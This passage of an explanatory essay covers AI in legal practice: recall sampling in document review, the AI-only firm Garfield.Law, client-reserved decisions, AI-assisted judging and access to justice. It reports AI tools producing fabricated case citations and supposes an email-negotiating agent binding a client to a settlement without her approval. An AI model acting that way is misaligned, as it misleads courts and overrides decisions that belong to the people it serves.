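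Lawyers can check what the software missed with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents it discarded. Suppose the software finds 800 relevant documents and discards 100,000. Lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 3 relevant ones.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of discarded documents that are relevant | 3 / 1,500 | 0.2% |
| Relevant documents missed | 0.2% × 100,000 | About 200 |
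| Recall, the share of relevant documents found | 800 / (800 + 200) | About 80% |

Even a poor search can produce a figure as low as 0.2%. If the software had found only 200 relevant documents and the sample had given the same result, recall would have been 50%.

Three documents are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 41 missed documents to about 583, so recall could be from 58% to 95%. If the lawyers read 6,000 discarded documents and found 12 relevant ones, the estimate would still be 80%, but the interval would narrow to between 70% and 89%. Reviewers' mistakes also affect the estimate. If they recognise only 80% of the relevant documents they read, the software has probably missed about 250, and recall is 76%.

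Courts accept searches in which lawyers don't read every document because the parties owe each other only a reasonable search, and because manual review isn't better. In a 2011 analysis of a document-search competition, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack reported that technology-assisted review found an average of 77% of the relevant documents, compared with 59% for manual review. Having a lawyer read every document would also have cost far more.

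The precedent covers only some mistakes. A good average is little help if one of the 200 missed documents is the email that proves fraud. The software might also hand over a confidential letter between the client and her lawyer. A court can order the other side to return it, but nobody can make them forget what they read, so lawyers tend to check likely privileged documents much more closely. It would also be unacceptable for only 80% of the citations in a brief to be real.

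### Garfield.Law

In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. The firm helps businesses in England and Wales recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court.

A user uploads an invoice and any contract. The software checks whether the claim is valid and within the time limit, and whether the debtor is solvent. It then drafts a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. If the debtor doesn't pay, it drafts the claim. Litigating AI's *Introducing Garfield AI*, a podcast Young hosts, explains that the user approves and pays for the court documents before the software sends them. The software can also respond to a defence and prepare the papers for trial.

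The SRA requires the client to approve every step and doesn't allow the system to propose case law, which removes the main source of fabricated citations. Named solicitors are accountable for all the system's outputs, and the firm must carry insurance.

The client's approval and the solicitor's check catch different errors. A plumber suing a customer over an unpaid bill knows whether he finished the job and whether the customer has already paid half, but he probably can't tell whether the claim form states the right legal basis. His approval alone would be a weak safeguard against legal mistakes, even at an approval density of 100%.

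Young began by checking everything himself, which Law Gazette noted wouldn't be viable if the business took off. He told the legal podcast The Geek in Review (2025) that it wasn't realistic in the long term and that he would move to sampling. Most of his attention would go to defended cases, which he put at 2% to 5% of the total. He argued that small claims produce a limited range of documents, so a large enough set would let the firm measure accuracy mathematically.

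It makes sense to concentrate on defended cases because they are harder and rarer. If 2% to 5% of 600 claims were defended, Young would have seen only 12 to 30 defended cases. Even with no errors in 30 cases, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%.

Undefended claims have a different weakness, which is that nobody else may check them. The other side and a judge examine a defended claim, but if the debtor doesn't respond, the court can enter a default judgment without considering the evidence. Suppose the software treats a paid invoice as unpaid, the user carelessly approves the claim and the debtor has moved house. The debtor might discover the mistake only when the judgment harms her credit record. Any sample should therefore include plenty of undefended claims, and the firm should check payment records for all of them.

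Garfield had agreed with the SRA to spend its first six months quietly, but journalists noticed it, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*. By June 2026, users had started more than 600 claims, and Garfield had recovered or resolved more than £500,000 for them. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that a freelance HR consultant, Tamires Camal Taquidir, won £7,000 in unpaid fees and defeated a counterclaim in Garfield's first trial. Garfield drafted the claim and four witness statements, and a human barrister argued the case for three hours. The consultant paid Garfield about £400, according to PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court*.

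One victory shows that the documents were good enough for one judge, and the totals measure how much people use the service. The share of drafts that Young had to correct would be better evidence for reviewing only a sample of drafts. Neither Legal Futures nor Slaughter and May mentions a switch to sampling in its account of the trial.

### Six kinds of legal work

| Work | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Who bears the loss? | Who could detect it? |
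|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Yes, until someone relies on it | Client | A lawyer who reads the sources |
| Drafting a contract | After signing, usually only if the other side agrees | Client | A lawyer before signing, or perhaps nobody until a dispute |
| Reviewing a contract | Easily before the deal, rarely afterwards | Client | A lawyer who reads the original |
| Filing in court | Often, but a missed deadline can end the case | Client, opponent and court | Opponent and judge |
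| Settlement | Rarely | Client | The client, if someone explains the offer |
| Judging | On appeal, if the loser can pay for one | The losing party, and others if the decision sets a precedent | The loser's lawyer and a higher court |

An agent might run 300 searches to find 12 decisions for a brief. The lawyer doesn't need to review the searches, but she should read all 12 decisions before she files. Reading them won't reveal a decision the agent missed, and American lawyers must tell the court about binding authority directly against their position if the other side hasn't. She therefore needs a second search, preferably with a different tool, for cases that hurt her client.

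Contracts need careful review even when they look routine. An opponent in court has good reason to expose a fake citation within weeks, but a missing clause in a lease may go unnoticed for ten years, and the other side may benefit from the omission. The lawyer who approves the draft could be the last person with both the skill and the motive to notice it. A company with 2,000 nearly identical sales contracts can approve the template and audit a sample, but a contract to sell the company itself needs to be read in full.

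A filing affects more people than the client who pays for it. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a ruling in which the New York judge Linda Kevins pointed out that fabricated citations waste the opponent's and the court's time and money, and may harm the judges whose names appear on the bogus opinions. A client can't consent to these harms on other people's behalf, so a lawyer must check a filing even if her client would accept the risk in return for a lower bill.

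### What only the client may decide

Under the ABA's model rules, the client decides whether to settle. In a criminal case, the defendant also decides whether to plead guilty, give up a jury trial or testify. The lawyer advises on these decisions and chooses most of the legal methods after consulting the client.

An agent that negotiates by email could settle a case without the client's agreement, because a message accepting an offer can create a binding settlement. Suppose the client is a former employee claiming $20,000 in unpaid wages, and the company offers $12,000. Even if the agent correctly predicts that a court would award her $11,000, she may refuse the offer because she wants a public judgment, or be willing to accept $8,000 because she has to pay rent by Friday. Her lawyer has to check the terms and explain them to her, but can't accept the offer without her approval.

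The model rules let the client authorise certain steps in advance, so she doesn't necessarily have to approve each offer as it arrives. She could tell her lawyer to accept anything above $14,000 and reject anything below $6,000, and the agent would then escalate only the offers in between. She can withdraw that authority at any time, and the lawyer should ask her again if something important changes, for example if someone finds an email that strengthens the claim.

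If a client approves a brief that cites an invented case, the lawyer is still responsible, because the client's permission can't make a false statement to the court acceptable.

### AI in judging

England's guidance for judges makes them personally responsible for anything produced in their name, including material produced with AI. Lord Justice Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, has said that the use of AI must be consistent with judges' duty to "protect the integrity of the administration of justice". The EU AI Act treats systems that help judges research and apply the law as high-risk.

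Judges, like lawyers, can miss fabrications. In 2025, a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce order because the trial judge had relied on cases that didn't exist, apparently after signing a draft prepared by the husband's lawyer. That same year, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later explained that an intern or a law clerk had used AI and the drafts had gone out without the usual review.

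These failures are more serious than a bad brief, because courts are supposed to catch other people's mistakes. If a lawyer and a judge's clerk use the same model, it may give both the same wrong answer, so the clerk should read the cited decisions before asking an AI about them. Courts can use AI more freely to schedule hearings or transcribe testimony, as long as someone can compare the transcript with the recording.

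Private arbitration leaves more room to experiment because both sides agree to it. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. The AI drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews and issues it. Written disputes are a sensible place to begin because nobody has to assess a witness. Low cost alone wouldn't justify extending the method to evictions, since a tenant can't choose to stay out of court.

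### People who can't afford a lawyer

For many people, the alternative to an AI whose work no lawyer reviews is no legal help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help or not enough for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems.

Review can easily cost more than the AI does. If a solicitor in Taquidir's case had spent an hour on each of six documents, at £200 an hour, the bill would have risen from £400 to £1,600. The winner of a small claim in England usually can't recover that money from the loser. Taquidir might have paid that much to pursue £7,000, but few people would to pursue £1,500.

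In an invented example, 1,000 people have to answer a debt claim. A service with a lawyer's review gets 95% of answers right, but only 100 people can afford it, so 95 get a correct answer. An unreviewed service gets 80% right and 700 people use it, so 560 get a correct answer and 140 get a wrong one. Which service is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Someone who would otherwise have lost by default may be no worse off, but someone who admits a debt she didn't owe loses a defence she could have raised later with a charity's help.

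Some evidence suggests that AI can help people without lawyers. Rose (2026) reports in *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* that an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training used AI to win a claim against the energy company SSE, which had tried to charge him over a defunct meter. But a doctoral student is better placed than most people to spot a bad argument, and people who lose with AI's help seldom appear in the news.

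LawFairy, another firm authorised by the SRA, uses AI more sparingly. Its software applies fixed rules to decide which of more than 70 UK immigration routes fits a person, and generative AI only helps with the interface. The assessment costs £149. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes a Swiss man whose adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. The software identified the right one, then a solicitor found further problems and handled the application until it was approved. Lawyers can test fixed rules thoroughly before release, so they may not need to check each result. But applicants choose whether to pay for a solicitor, and those who most need one may not realise it.

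In the United States, such services also face rules against unauthorised practice, which in most situations allow only lawyers to give other people legal advice. A person may represent herself, and a company may sell her blank forms, but software that tells her which defence to raise could break the law even if its advice is correct. The rules also apply to people, including volunteers whom Upsolve, a New York charity, wanted to train to give free advice on debt claims though they weren't lawyers. A judge allowed it in 2022, but an appeals court set that order aside in 2025 and sent the case back to the lower court.

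England restricts fewer activities. Anyone may give general legal advice, but conducting litigation requires authorisation, so Young approached the SRA. His firm could then offer the service under a regulator's supervision and avoid a dispute with one over whether it was legal.

The International Bar Association's *Future of law* points to Utah and Arizona as states that allow new kinds of legal provider. Since 2020, Utah's Supreme Court has run a regulatory sandbox in which approved companies can offer services that the usual rules forbid, including some without a lawyer, while officials monitor complaints. Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms since 2021. This makes it easier to raise money for an AI service, but a lawyer is still responsible for the legal advice, so only Utah's approach can remove the lawyer's approval.

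Unauthorised-practice rules protect people from bad advice. The US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its output was as good as a lawyer's, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. But a ban on all unreviewed advice applies the same rule to a letter about a $200 deposit as to an asylum claim. States could instead let tested services handle problems where a mistake does little harm and the person can try again, and spend public money on lawyers for evictions, deportations and custody disputes. They would need to test those services with the people who will use them, since a tenant who leaves out the date of her eviction notice can get a wrong answer from software that scores well on questions written by lawyers.
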